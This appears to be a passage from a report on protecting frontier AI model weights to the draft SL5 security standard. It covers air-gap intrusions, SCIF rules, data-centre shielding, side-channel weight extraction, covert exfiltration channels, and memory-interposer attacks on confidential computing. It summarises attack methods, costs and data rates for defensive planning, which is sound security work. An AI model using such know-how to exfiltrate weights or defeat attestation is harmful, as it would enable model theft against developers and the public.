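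Such a network might still not stop a top-priority operation. The attackers used simple tools because they worked, so the record shows only the minimum that states can do. Of the operations described here, probably only Stuxnet comes close to the kind SL5 is meant to withstand. RAND's experts thought that a top-priority operation would more likely than not get into a disconnected network at an ordinary company. The public cases can't confirm that, but they are consistent with the view that disconnecting a network isn't enough by itself.

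The absence of very large thefts is also hard to interpret, because these spies were after documents, which are small, and may have had no reason to take more. An air gap doesn't in itself limit how much data a thief can carry. A USB drive that holds a terabyte and writes 100 MB per second fills up in under three hours. Removing or disabling ports, searching people on the way out, and blocking machines from writing the weights to a drive would stop him. Few of the networks in the public record seem to have had all of these protections, so the record can't show how well they work.

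### What is different about an AI cluster?

An isolated computer at an embassy needs a few files a week. An AI company's cluster takes in training data all the time, and its researchers write new code every day. The makers of its chips and servers issue software updates. Parts wear out, so there is a steady supply of replacements, and of technicians to fit them. Any of these deliveries can bring in malicious code, and it doesn't even have to be aimed at the company. Infosecurity Magazine's *USB Drives Used as Trojan Horses By Camaro Dragon* tells of an employee of a European healthcare institution who shared a presentation with a colleague at a conference in Asia. He came home with Chinese espionage malware on his USB drive, and it spread through the hospital's computers. (They weren't air-gapped.)

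The staging area in the SL5 draft standard would catch some of this, but inspection tools are still weak, so it seems safer to assume that a top-priority operation will eventually get some code in.

Once malware is inside a weight enclave, sending it instructions could be easier than it was at the embassy, where GoldenJackal had to wait for somebody to carry a drive across the room. The enclave receives questions from the surrounding network all day, and an attacker who controls a machine on that network could hide commands in them, much as Velvet Ant did with web requests. An outside attacker would still have to cross the outer air gap first, unless an insider helped.

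Most of the protection therefore has to come from stopping data on its way out, which is also the part the public record covers least. The limit on the enclave's outgoing line doesn't apply to the encrypted disks that couriers would routinely carry out. Those disks could hold as much data as a thief wants, and their main protection would be the encryption and the guards. Broken storage drives are also a risk if the company sends them back to the manufacturer, and destroying them on site would be safer.

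An intruder who does get in may also be very hard to remove. Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* reports that Sygnia's team couldn't download clean copies of the software that Velvet Ant had replaced, because the network had no internet access. A mistake in replacing it could have locked the administrators out of their machines, so the team built a replica of the whole system in a laboratory and tested every step on it first. An AI company would have to do the same for thousands of servers, and bring in the clean software through checks that the intruder had already got past.

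## What kind of building would be needed?

Most known intrusions into air-gapped networks began when somebody carried a drive into a room. The SL5 draft standard therefore needs rules for rooms, which come from the American intelligence agencies. A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that the US government has accredited for its most sensitive intelligence material. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2010, and its technical standards specify how to build one.

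The walls, floor and ceiling of a SCIF must form one continuous shell. In many offices the walls stop at the suspended ceiling, so a burglar can lift a tile and climb over. SCIF walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling. The Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) lists the usual materials as studs with plywood and steel mesh, or concrete, with bars across any duct a person might crawl through. Holes for pipes and cables are weak points, so Emersion Design's guide for architects, *Secure Design* (2026), recommends mounting equipment on the wall's surface instead of cutting into it. The draft standard also bans windows unless a safety code requires one. Such a window must not open, and it needs shielding against light and radio.

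The shell also has to muffle speech. The usual sound ratings are 45 and 50, roughly the number of decibels by which the wall reduces the sound of a conversation. KL Security's *Storage of Monetary Funds* (2020), a vendor's blog, notes that this soundproofing protects against people overhearing but not against deliberate interception with equipment. A room built to ICD 705 also doesn't block radio signals without separate shielding, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*.

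Sensors cover every entrance, and motion detectors cover the space inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock all secret material in approved containers whenever the room is empty, or within five minutes if material is left out.

Nobody can lock a running server in a safe, so a data centre would presumably fall under the five-minute rule. A burglar who connected a USB drive that writes 100 MB per second would need ten minutes to copy 60 GB, the smallest useful version of a 1 TB model. Guards would catch him if they came after five minutes but not if they came after 15. With a drive ten times as fast, he would finish in one minute, so guards alone aren't enough.

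The official standard, *ICS 705-1*, allows weaker construction and slower guard response inside the United States if the SCIF has enough other layers of security around it. The draft also calls for outer layers, such as fences and controlled buildings, but does not say whether a company could relax its requirements in the same way. A company probably shouldn't do so if it is defending against a top-priority state operation.

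### Red zones and escorts

Thiergart and colleagues call a space built to these rules a Red Zone. Every machine that can reach protected information over the network has to be in a Red Zone. Black Zones may be in the same building, but they have no network path to that information.

This rule applies to desks as well as servers. A researcher in San Francisco who uses the SL5 Network would have to work in a Red Zone, without windows, wireless devices or video calls. To get in, he would pass through a mantrap, a small vestibule with two interlocking doors. It would check his identity in more than one way and use sensors to detect anyone following him in.

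Only people with the highest of the draft's five private clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including staff with the second-highest clearance and suppliers' technicians, needs a continuous escort, and the company logs what they do.

These rules make sense for a server hall but fit an office badly. The draft reserves the highest clearance for the custodians of the weights, yet everyone working on the outer network is in a Red Zone. If the rules were applied literally, the company would have to either vet its entire research staff as custodians or assign escorts to most of them. A later version will presumably have separate rules for offices.

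The draft also requires inspectors to examine critical hardware with X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests before its first use and periodically afterwards. Visitors' belongings need checking too. The British government's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) advises that anything brought into a data centre that can store, record or transmit data is a risk.

### What changes in a data centre

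A data centre for frontier AI may draw hundreds of megawatts, and no existing set of rules quite fits it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed the most widely used security standards and found that none was designed for AI training. ICD 705 addresses spying by states, but it mainly covers rooms where people read and discuss secrets. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated directive, plus supplements for AI data centres.

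A large data centre cooled by outside air could not be a continuous enclosure. Nearly all the electricity that enters it turns into heat, which has to leave through the shell. If a site drew 300 megawatts and air carried the heat away, warming by 12°C and moving at 5 metres per second, the shell would need about 4,000 square metres of openings for the air to leave and as much again for it to enter.

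Water is a far better coolant. If it warms by 10°C, the site needs about 7 cubic metres per second, which would fit through 15 half-metre-wide pipes going in and 15 coming out. Heat exchangers at the perimeter could keep the water inside the shell separate from the water outside. Technicians could then service the pumps and chillers without entering the shell, in line with NPSA's advice to keep such equipment outside the data hall.

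Equipment outside the shell, however, is easier to sabotage. An attacker who destroys the chillers stops the computers without going near the weights. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes attacks on Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf that damaged buildings, cut the power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage. Thiergart and colleagues say that the parts of ICD 705 a company needs depend on whether it is worried about sabotage as well as theft.

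Many data centres house several companies. Lawfare reports that more than 90 per cent of public data centres worldwide use this arrangement, called colocation, and that the tenants share electricity, cooling and network connections. A tenant therefore doesn't fully control who works on the equipment that keeps its servers running. The draft leaves open how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression, and whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

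Attackers could also gain access through the builders. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an unfinished online tool for selecting controls, includes "Distrust Construction Firms" as an optional assumption. A company that expects an attacker with $1 billion seems to have little reason to omit it.

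Parts will keep failing after the site is built. If it has 200,000 AI chips and 5 per cent of them fail each year, staff will have to replace 10,000 a year, or about 27 a day, not counting cables, fans and power supplies. If each replacement takes two security-cleared people an hour, the site needs about seven such people working full shifts every day, which a large company can afford. X-raying and testing every new part would be more work, though the company could build up a stock of inspected spares.

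The site could also replace broken chips less often. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft, discusses software that can "bypass faulty hardware", as quoted in the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. If the software skips only the broken chips and technicians come once a quarter, the site loses on average about 0.6 per cent of its capacity. If each broken chip disables a whole eight-chip server, the loss is about 5 per cent. Even that loss may be reasonable if it means technicians enter four times a year instead of every day.

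### Can a company certify itself?

A real SCIF needs a government accrediting official, who has to sponsor the project before planning starts. The draft instead gives this role to the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager.

The main argument for self-certification is practical. A company without classified government work may have no official to sponsor it for government accreditation, so requiring accreditation could prevent it from reaching SL5. Self-certification also suits the Task Force's plan for companies to be able to switch on SL5 within six months. And government inspectors would have no agreed rules for inspecting an AI data centre. NIST put the SL5 draft on the agenda of a July 2026 workshop (NIST, 2026), but that is far short of inspecting buildings against it.

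Thiergart and colleagues question whether private self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation, and ask what the answer implies for the site's actual security.

Outsiders have little reason to take a company's certification of its own building as evidence that the site would withstand a state. The security officer who certifies it works for the people who want the building open, and a delay could leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle. Even an honest officer may miss things, because he has probably seen few buildings of this kind and doesn't have the government's secret knowledge of how foreign services have broken into others. Self-certification is still useful for making a company check its own work.

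A company could let outsiders check more of the evidence without handing the decision to the government. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes combining signed statements from the hardware with tamper-evident cameras and door logs, and showing the results to third parties. This would make an unescorted visit harder to hide, but it would not reveal a device that a builder sealed into the wall before the cameras were switched on.

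### Frontier models on classified networks

Frontier models already run in secure government facilities. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* reports that Anthropic's Claude was one of the few available for classified work before 2026, mostly through the software company Palantir's Maven platform. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos guards nuclear material, and the laboratory's *Engineering Standards Manual* (2026) describes layered access controls, with separate inspection programmes for each type of security area.

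The Pentagon's arrangements are larger. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The prototypes built under these contracts became the basis of the AI tools now on its classified networks (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to run their systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*). Impact Levels are the Pentagon's security grades for cloud services, and Level 6 covers information classified as Secret. Oracle soon became the eighth company, and it says its government cloud also supports Top Secret work (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*).

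The Pentagon left Anthropic out after a dispute over limits on military use. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that military users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. He has an interest in saying so, but the move suggests that an organisation can replace the models on its classified networks within months.

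These deployments mostly use secure clouds that already existed, so they don't show that anyone can build a new AI facility to this standard. They also show little about training. The published accounts describe companies running models for government users, and perhaps adapting them, but not training a frontier model from scratch, which would need far more chips in one place.

Working under government restrictions may also be slow. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on GenAI.mil, a government platform where the official could not build AI agents. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes that platform's ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified work. The official's estimate is only one person's impression, but an AI company trying to automate its research could not accept a slowdown anywhere near that size.

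The precedents show even less about resisting a top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues would build a complete SL5 standard by adding controls to Impact Level 6, while RAND's benchmark is protection equivalent to Top Secret. The companies also sell many of the same models, or close relatives, to the public from ordinary data centres, where a spy could steal them more easily. A model that existed only on a classified network would be a better test, but none of the published arrangements describes one.

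## Can electromagnetic or acoustic leakage give the weights away?

A running computer gives off radio waves, heat and noise, and some of these pass through ordinary walls, so keeping people away from the machines does not stop all leakage. Researchers have used such emissions to recover individual weights from small chips, usually with a probe on the circuit board. No published experiment has come close to recovering all the weights of a frontier model. An encryption key is much easier to steal this way because it is so short.

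### How a computation leaks

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch draws a little current, and the changing current produces magnetic fields and radio waves. The changes also travel down the power cable. Some components vibrate faintly as the load varies, making noise. Some computations take longer than others, so timing alone can reveal something about them.

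*TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a declassified National Security Agency history, describes how the US military learned during the Second World War that its encryption equipment could leak secrets. Bell Telephone had supplied a machine that encrypted teleprinter messages. A Bell engineer noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory jumped whenever the machine worked, and that he could read the original messages from the jumps. The Army doubted that this mattered in practice, so Bell's engineers set up their equipment across a New York street from an Army code room, about 25 metres away. They recorded for an hour, and a few hours later they had about three-quarters of the secret text. The machine was leaking the unencrypted messages, so they didn't have to break the encryption. TEMPEST later became the government's name for the problem and the defences against it.

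Few people outside governments took much notice of electromagnetic leakage until 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that he could reproduce the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) notes that he was the first to publish on this risk using equipment that anyone could buy. In the 1990s, researchers began to extract encryption keys from smartcards by measuring their power use and timing.

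### From a faint signal to a weight

Reading a weight from leakage is harder than reading a screen, because the signal doesn't show the weight directly. The attacker has to guess the weight and check the guess against the signal.

Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by an input of 3 and stores the result in place of a zero. If the weight is 3, the result is 9, or 1001 in binary, so two bits change. If the weight is 5, the result is 15, or 1111, so four bits change. Changing four bits gives off slightly more energy than changing two. An attacker who knows the inputs can work out how many bits each possible weight would change for each input, then pick the weight whose predicted bit changes best match the recordings. The difference is tiny and thousands of other operations run at the same time, so the attacker may need millions of recordings.

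In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a graphics chip (GPU) this way. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for products such as drones and cameras. They removed the heatsink and held a probe next to components on the board. A neural network adds up the products of its weights and inputs step by step, so once they knew one weight, they could calculate the running total and move on to the next. For the older board, they needed up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect. Each weight then took about six minutes to analyze.

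*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) improved the method by adding up the signals from all the calculations that use the same weight at the same time. It also attacked the part of the chip that performs most of the computation in large language models. On the newer Jetson board, the attack recovered every weight in one layer of a small network.

In their other experiment, Horvath and colleagues put an antenna a metre from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, with a sheet of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. After two million recordings, they tried to identify three weights, assuming for each that they already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They conclude that the leak is real but that exploiting it is "not yet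 practical".

| Attack | Device | Position of sensor | Recordings | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Nano | On the board | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters from two layers |
| BarraCUDA | Jetson Orin Nano | On the board | Up to 3 million | 316 weights from one layer |
| Kraken | Jetson Orin Nano | At the chip | A few hundred thousand or fewer for a typical weight | All 288 weights of one layer |
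| Kraken | RTX 4090 | 1 metre away, through glass | 2 million | One weight, and short lists for two others |

### Architecture is easier to steal than weights

A network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. Different layers produce visibly different patterns in the leakage, so an attacker can recognise them without measuring single bits. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia and Xiao did this with a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable. TPUXtract (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) is an attack that recovers the layer settings of networks on Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip, from the chip's radio emissions. *"Energon"* (2025) is about identifying transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, from a GPU's power use and temperature.

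None of these attacks yields a usable model. The architecture could still be valuable to a competitor, and the SL5 draft standard includes research secrets among the things to protect. Recovering the architecture is also a first step towards extracting the weights, because BarraCUDA works only if the attacker already knows it.

### What would it take to record a frontier model?

A model of 1 TB with 16 bits per weight has 500 billion weights. At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight, the analysis would take one computer 5.7 million years, or 100,000 computers 57 years. This computing time is not a reliable barrier, because better methods need fewer recordings and a state can buy many computers.

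Collecting the recordings is a bigger problem. The Jetson Orin Nano has eight of the blocks that do a GPU's calculations, while a data-centre GPU has more than a hundred. Horvath and colleagues expect an attacker to need several probes for one large GPU. A frontier model is also spread over many GPUs, each holding a different part. The attacker would have to place probes close to all of those chips without overheating the chips, and learn what inputs each one was processing. Anyone with that much access to a weight enclave could probably find an easier way to steal the weights, such as tapping the memory directly.

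From further away, one antenna would pick up thousands of chips at once, all working on different data. On the newer Jetson board, where one stored result can depend on several weights, the attackers simplified the problem by setting some inputs to zero. Attackers can't do this with a language model, because it converts every word into a fixed list of numbers before the first calculation. All these attacks also need the weights to stay the same over many recordings, but training changes them at every step.

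An important exception is a model made by slightly adjusting one that anyone can download, as many companies do. A thief who has the original needs only the adjustments, which can be a small fraction of the weights. Horvath and colleagues have this case in mind. The exception matters much less to a frontier company that also keeps the original secret.

### When malware does the transmitting

An attacker who gets malware onto the machine can make it transmit deliberately, for example by accessing memory in a pattern that produces a radio signal. This covert channel is much easier to receive than an accidental leak, because the malware can encode the data clearly and repeat it. The malware can also send the weights themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to deduce them.

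Most covert channels are very slow. *LED-it-GO* (2017) lists earlier methods, which range from heat, at 1 to 8 bits per hour, to radio, at up to 1,000 or even 4,800 bits per second over roughly 5 to 10 metres. Its own method blinks a computer's hard-drive light and reaches 4,000 bits per second. *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020) uses a computer's power supply as a loudspeaker and reaches 5 bits per second at six metres. *MAGNETO* (2018) sends data to a phone by magnetic field, at 5 bits per second within 3 cm, and concludes that the method suits only small amounts of data, such as keys and passwords.

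*BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020) reports by far the fastest channel, which sends up to 300,000 bits per second by radio from a computer's memory.

| Signal | Rate (bits) | 256-bit key | 60 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, at 40 cm | 8 an hour | 32 hours | 7 million years | 114 million years |
| Sound, at 6 m | 5 per second | 51 seconds | 3,000 years | 51,000 years |
| Radio, at about 5–10 m | 1,000 per second | 0.26 seconds | 15 years | 254 years |
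| Hard-drive light | 4,000 per second | 0.06 seconds | 4 years | 63 years |
| BitJabber | 300,000 per second | 0.001 seconds | 19 days | 10 months |

At 1,000 bits per second, a thief could extract a key in a quarter of a second, but would need about 250 years for the whole model and 15 years for the 60 GB that might be enough for a useful copy.

These times are for one machine. If malware ran on 1,000 servers and each sent a different part of the model at 1,000 bits per second, the whole terabyte would leak in about three months. The thief would need receivers within a few metres of every server and a way to separate 1,000 signals. This would be difficult, but perhaps feasible for an operation with $1 billion that has already compromised 1,000 servers in a weight enclave.

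Covert channels also bypass the limit on outgoing data. For a 1 TB model, that limit might be about 2,500 bits per second for the entire enclave. A single blinking light could exceed that rate, and the hardware that counts outgoing data would not detect it. The limit therefore works only if data cannot leave the enclave any other way, which is a good reason to shield the enclave even if passive listening never becomes practical.

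ESET's survey found no real attack that used electromagnetic or acoustic leakage. Attackers relied on USB drives instead, so if SL5 removes those drives, past attacks will be a poor guide to future ones.

### Keys, screens and conversations

Shielding mainly protects small secrets. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) points out that a key is short and has a fixed length, while a network may have billions of parameters. *SoK* (2023), a survey of acoustic attacks, cites work by Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, who extracted encryption keys from laptops by listening to them. None of the experiments described here recovered weights from sound.

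A stolen key is useless without the file it unlocks, such as the encrypted weights on a disk travelling between sites. A company can make the theft harder by using a new key for every disk and destroying the key after the transfer, so that a thief has to steal the right key and the right disk at about the same time. The draft standard also calls for the AI chip to keep its keys in a store that the rest of the server can't read. Malware on the server could then transmit a key only if it had also broken into the chip.

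A spy can use stolen research ideas at once, without a second theft. A 1,000-word memo is about 6 KB, which takes 48 seconds to leak at 1,000 bits per second. The screens in a research office may be easier to read from a distance than anything in the server hall, because a screen shows the same picture many times a second and van Eck reproduced a screen's image without malware.

### What 100 decibels means

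Thiergart and colleagues want radio shielding around every Red Zone and shielded racks for the systems that process the weights. For the racks, they cite NSA 94-106, a published specification for shielded enclosures. It calls for 100 decibels of attenuation against radio waves up to 10 GHz, which lets out only one ten-billionth of the signal's power.

A shield that cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion weakens it as much as moving the listener from 1 metre to 100 kilometres away in open space. In an attack like Kraken's, the number of recordings needed grows roughly in proportion to the loss of power. With the same antenna behind the shield, two million recordings would become 20 quadrillion, which would take over 600 years to collect at a million per second. Horvath and colleagues agree that metal shielding would solve the problem at a distance.

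Shielding is much less effective against slowly changing magnetic fields. *ODINI* (2018) describes malware that uses magnetic fields to send data out of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio. The malware sent 1 bit per second at up to a metre, and 10 to 40 bits per second only within 20 cm. Sending a 256-bit key at the lower speed would take just over four minutes. The simplest defence is to keep people and unknown devices more than a few metres from the racks.

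Power cables need filters where they enter the shielded area, because a wire that passes through a shield can carry signals out like an antenna. The draft calls for dedicated power conditioning for the same reason. Data can travel by optical fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity.

### Shielding a rack that has to be cooled

A perfect metal box would be easy to design if nothing had to go in or out. An AI rack may draw 100 kilowatts, all of which becomes heat. Removing that heat with air that warms by 12°C would take about 7 cubic metres of air per second, a strong wind through an opening the size of the rack's door.

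Engineers cover the openings in a shield with metal honeycomb, which lets air through but blocks radio waves, because a radio wave fades quickly in a metal tube much narrower than half its wavelength. At 10 GHz, where the wavelength is 3 cm, cells 5 mm wide and 2 cm deep would in theory weaken the signal by about 100 decibels. But the cells also obstruct the air, so the fans would have to work much harder to keep it moving at the same speed.

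Water cooling makes shielding easier. The same rack would need only about 2.4 litres of water per second, which fits through a pipe 4 cm wide. The pipe is still a hole in the shield, and radio waves are about nine times shorter in water than in air, so they can pass through narrower pipes. But water also absorbs them, especially at high frequencies. Engineers would have to test the finished rack, because a calculation for a dry pipe could be badly wrong.

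The doors may cause more trouble than the cooling. A shielded door needs clean metal contact around its whole edge, and the contacts wear out. At a site with 200,000 chips where technicians replace 27 a day, somebody would be opening a rack about once an hour. While the rack was open, the company would have to either shut down everything in it or rely on the room's shielding.

### Noise and constant timing

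Other defences make the signal less informative. A company can add electrical noise, which forces an attacker to collect more recordings but won't stop one with enough time. Shuffling the order of the multiplications is better, because the attacker no longer knows which moment belongs to which weight. Masking mixes random numbers into the calculation, so the values the chip processes no longer match the attacker's predictions. Horvath and colleagues warn that masking slows the computation down, and a company with billions of dollars' worth of chips will notice even a small slowdown. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about adding side-channel protection to Google's existing edge chips, but a method for a small chip may not suit a data centre.

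Shielding cannot hide how long a model takes to answer, because anyone who can send it a question can time the response. Some networks save work by skipping multiplications by zero, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that used the resulting timing differences to predict a network's output. RAND's SL5 benchmark therefore requires every inference to take the same amount of time.

Following this literally would be expensive. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second, and its answers average 500 tokens but can reach 4,000. The average answer would be ready in 5 seconds, but the user would have to wait 40, as long as for the longest answer. The chips could work on other questions in the meantime, but anyone measuring their power use could still tell when each answer was finished. Hiding that too would require dummy work for the other 35 seconds, so the company would need eight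 times as much computing power. A cheaper compromise would be to pad answers to a few standard lengths and accept a small leak. For automated research, where nobody is waiting for each answer, the system could also release answers in batches at fixed times.

### How much shielding is enough?

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves two of the most expensive choices open: whether racks need the full NSA 94-106 attenuation or less, and which TEMPEST zone class a Red Zone should have. A zone class reflects how close an eavesdropper could get to the equipment. The further away the eavesdropper has to stay, the less shielding it needs.

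Against a top-priority state operation, the full shielding specification seems the safer choice for the racks that hold weights and keys, though there is a reasonable case for less. With 100 metres of guarded land around a rack, the signal reaching the fence is 40 decibels weaker than at 1 metre. A rack with 60 decibels of shielding would then leak as little signal to someone outside the fence as a 100-decibel rack leaks to someone standing next to it, and the room's shielding would weaken the signal further. But this reasoning fails if the receiver is inside the building, for instance because a builder sealed it into a wall. Distance also doesn't protect an office in San Francisco, where the nearest eavesdropper could be in the flat next door, so the offices need more attention than the draft gives them.

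TEMPEST/1-92, the government document that the draft cites for its TEMPEST measures, doesn't settle the question either. It sets out how laboratories should test equipment for leaks, not how to build a data centre, and the government blacked out much of the public copy. A company without the full text can buy shielding and measure its attenuation in decibels, but it can't check its equipment against the government's own limits. It also can't wait long for an answer, because the draft calls for building these measures in during construction.

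## Can chips protect the weights during computation?

Chips can only partly protect the weights during computation. A company can encrypt weights on a disk or in a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features for protecting data in use, can then hide them from the rest of the server. The products on sale give some protection against an attacker who has hacked the server's software. Intel and AMD, which make the server processors involved, don't claim to stop somebody who can reach the circuit board.

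In principle, a chip could compute on numbers that stay encrypted throughout, using a technique called homomorphic encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that the technique isn't yet practical at the scale and speed AI needs.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

An AI chip sits in a server next to an ordinary processor, which runs the operating system and loads data onto the AI chip. Engineers call this part of the server the host. Normally, whoever controls the host can read everything on the AI chip. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that, roughly as follows:

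1. The factory builds a secret key into the AI chip, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key. This is the root of trust, and every later step depends on nobody else having the secret key.
2. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its firmware.
3. It signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the root of trust. The signed statement is called an attestation.
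4. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list. If they match, it releases the key to the weights, in a form that only the protected hardware can read.
5. The chip blocks the host's access to part of its memory and decrypts the weights there.
6. The chip encrypts whatever it sends to other AI chips or back to the host.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips follow this outline but rely on the host's processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel feature called TDX first creates, on that processor, a virtual machine that even the host's operating system can't read. The system encrypts the link between the virtual machine and the GPU, and the links between GPUs. The GPU releases its session keys only after a check of attestations from both the Intel processor and the GPU.

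The GPU's hardware controls who may read its memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, according to *CloakLM* (2026), because the chip needs them for every pass through the model and encryption would slow it down too much. If a 1 TB model uses all its weights for every token and writes 100 tokens per second, its chips have to read 100 TB from memory each second.

### What the SL5 draft standard asks of AI chips

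Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to protect the weights by itself, even if an attacker controls the host, taps the cables or attacks the chip physically. Current products meet only some of their requirements.

| Requirement in the draft | Current products |
|---|---|
| AI chips encrypt the links between them | Blackwell does this |
| The AI chip itself shuts the host out of its memory | Blackwell depends on the host's processor |
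| The AI chip runs only signed code, down to single operations | Blackwell depends on the host's processor |
| Approved operations can't leak the weights in combination | No mechanism |
| The chip resists tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data | Manufacturers exclude physical attacks |

Nvidia's newer Rubin generation may close some of these gaps, but none of the tests or attacks described here involved it. The main open question is whether a Rubin GPU can lock out a hostile host without depending on the security of any other processor.

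Depending on the host is risky because its processor is complex and has flaws of its own. Researchers found several in 2026, all in AMD processors. In April, a team at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's equivalent of TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it worked every time and needed no physical access. It let a malicious host read the protected memory and forge attestations. AMD issued firmware updates, but by September *Mior* (2026) had shown another way to do much the same. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted the secret an older AMD server processor uses to derive its attestation key.

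None of these attacks breaks Intel's TDX, but they are a good reason not to make the safety of the weights depend on any host processor. Blackwell also relies on the host to manage the connections between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that on a server with Nvidia's B300 GPUs, the host runs the control software for the switches that connect them. The customer's protected machine can only check the state of those connections.

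Approved operations can also leak data in combination, even though each has a valid signature. Suppose one of them copies a block of memory to the host to output the model's answers. A compromised host could request the same operation for the block that holds the weights. The chip therefore has to check which data the operations work on, as well as their order.

### Physical attacks for under $1,000

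Server processors encrypt data before writing it to memory modules. In 2025, two teams published three attacks that defeat this protection. Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always looks the same after encryption, so an attacker watching the wires can recognise repeats even though he can't read the data. If he knows the processor is about to read one of 16 values, and has already seen what each looks like encrypted, he can tell which one it read. That gives him four bits of whatever secret determined the choice, so 64 such reads would reveal a 256-bit secret.

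An older Intel design for consumer processors changed the encryption with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, add that the simpler method let Intel increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. They also dispute that such attacks need an expensive laboratory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, but they spent less than $1,000 and used only second-hand electronics, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

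The TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. With such a key, the researchers could sign a false attestation on any processor. They then presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran AI workloads that passed every check without any protection. A key server relying on those checks would have sent the weights' decryption key to an unprotected machine.

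The same team's earlier attack, WireTap, works on servers with older memory. It targets SGX, an Intel feature that protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts its cost at under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that it extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, uses an interposer that costs less than €50 to redirect memory requests so that the attacker can reach protected data.

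*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that makes the memory silently ignore some writes. The processor later reads the old data, which decrypts normally, and cannot tell that it is out of date. Earlier interposers for current memory were bulky and forced the server to slow its memory down, which a defender might notice. The new one works at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* puts its cost at under $200.

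| Attack | Cost | Access needed | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Memory slot | Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Brief access to the motherboard | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Memory slot and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, signing keys on AMD, Nvidia's attestation check |
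| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Minutes at a memory slot and control of the server's software | Protected machines and attestation on Intel, less on AMD |

All four attacks targeted the host's memory, and none read weights from a GPU. Reaching the connections between a GPU and its memory would be much harder, because that memory is inside the chip's package, where there is no slot for an interposer. But the data on those connections isn't encrypted, so an attacker who reached them could read the weights.

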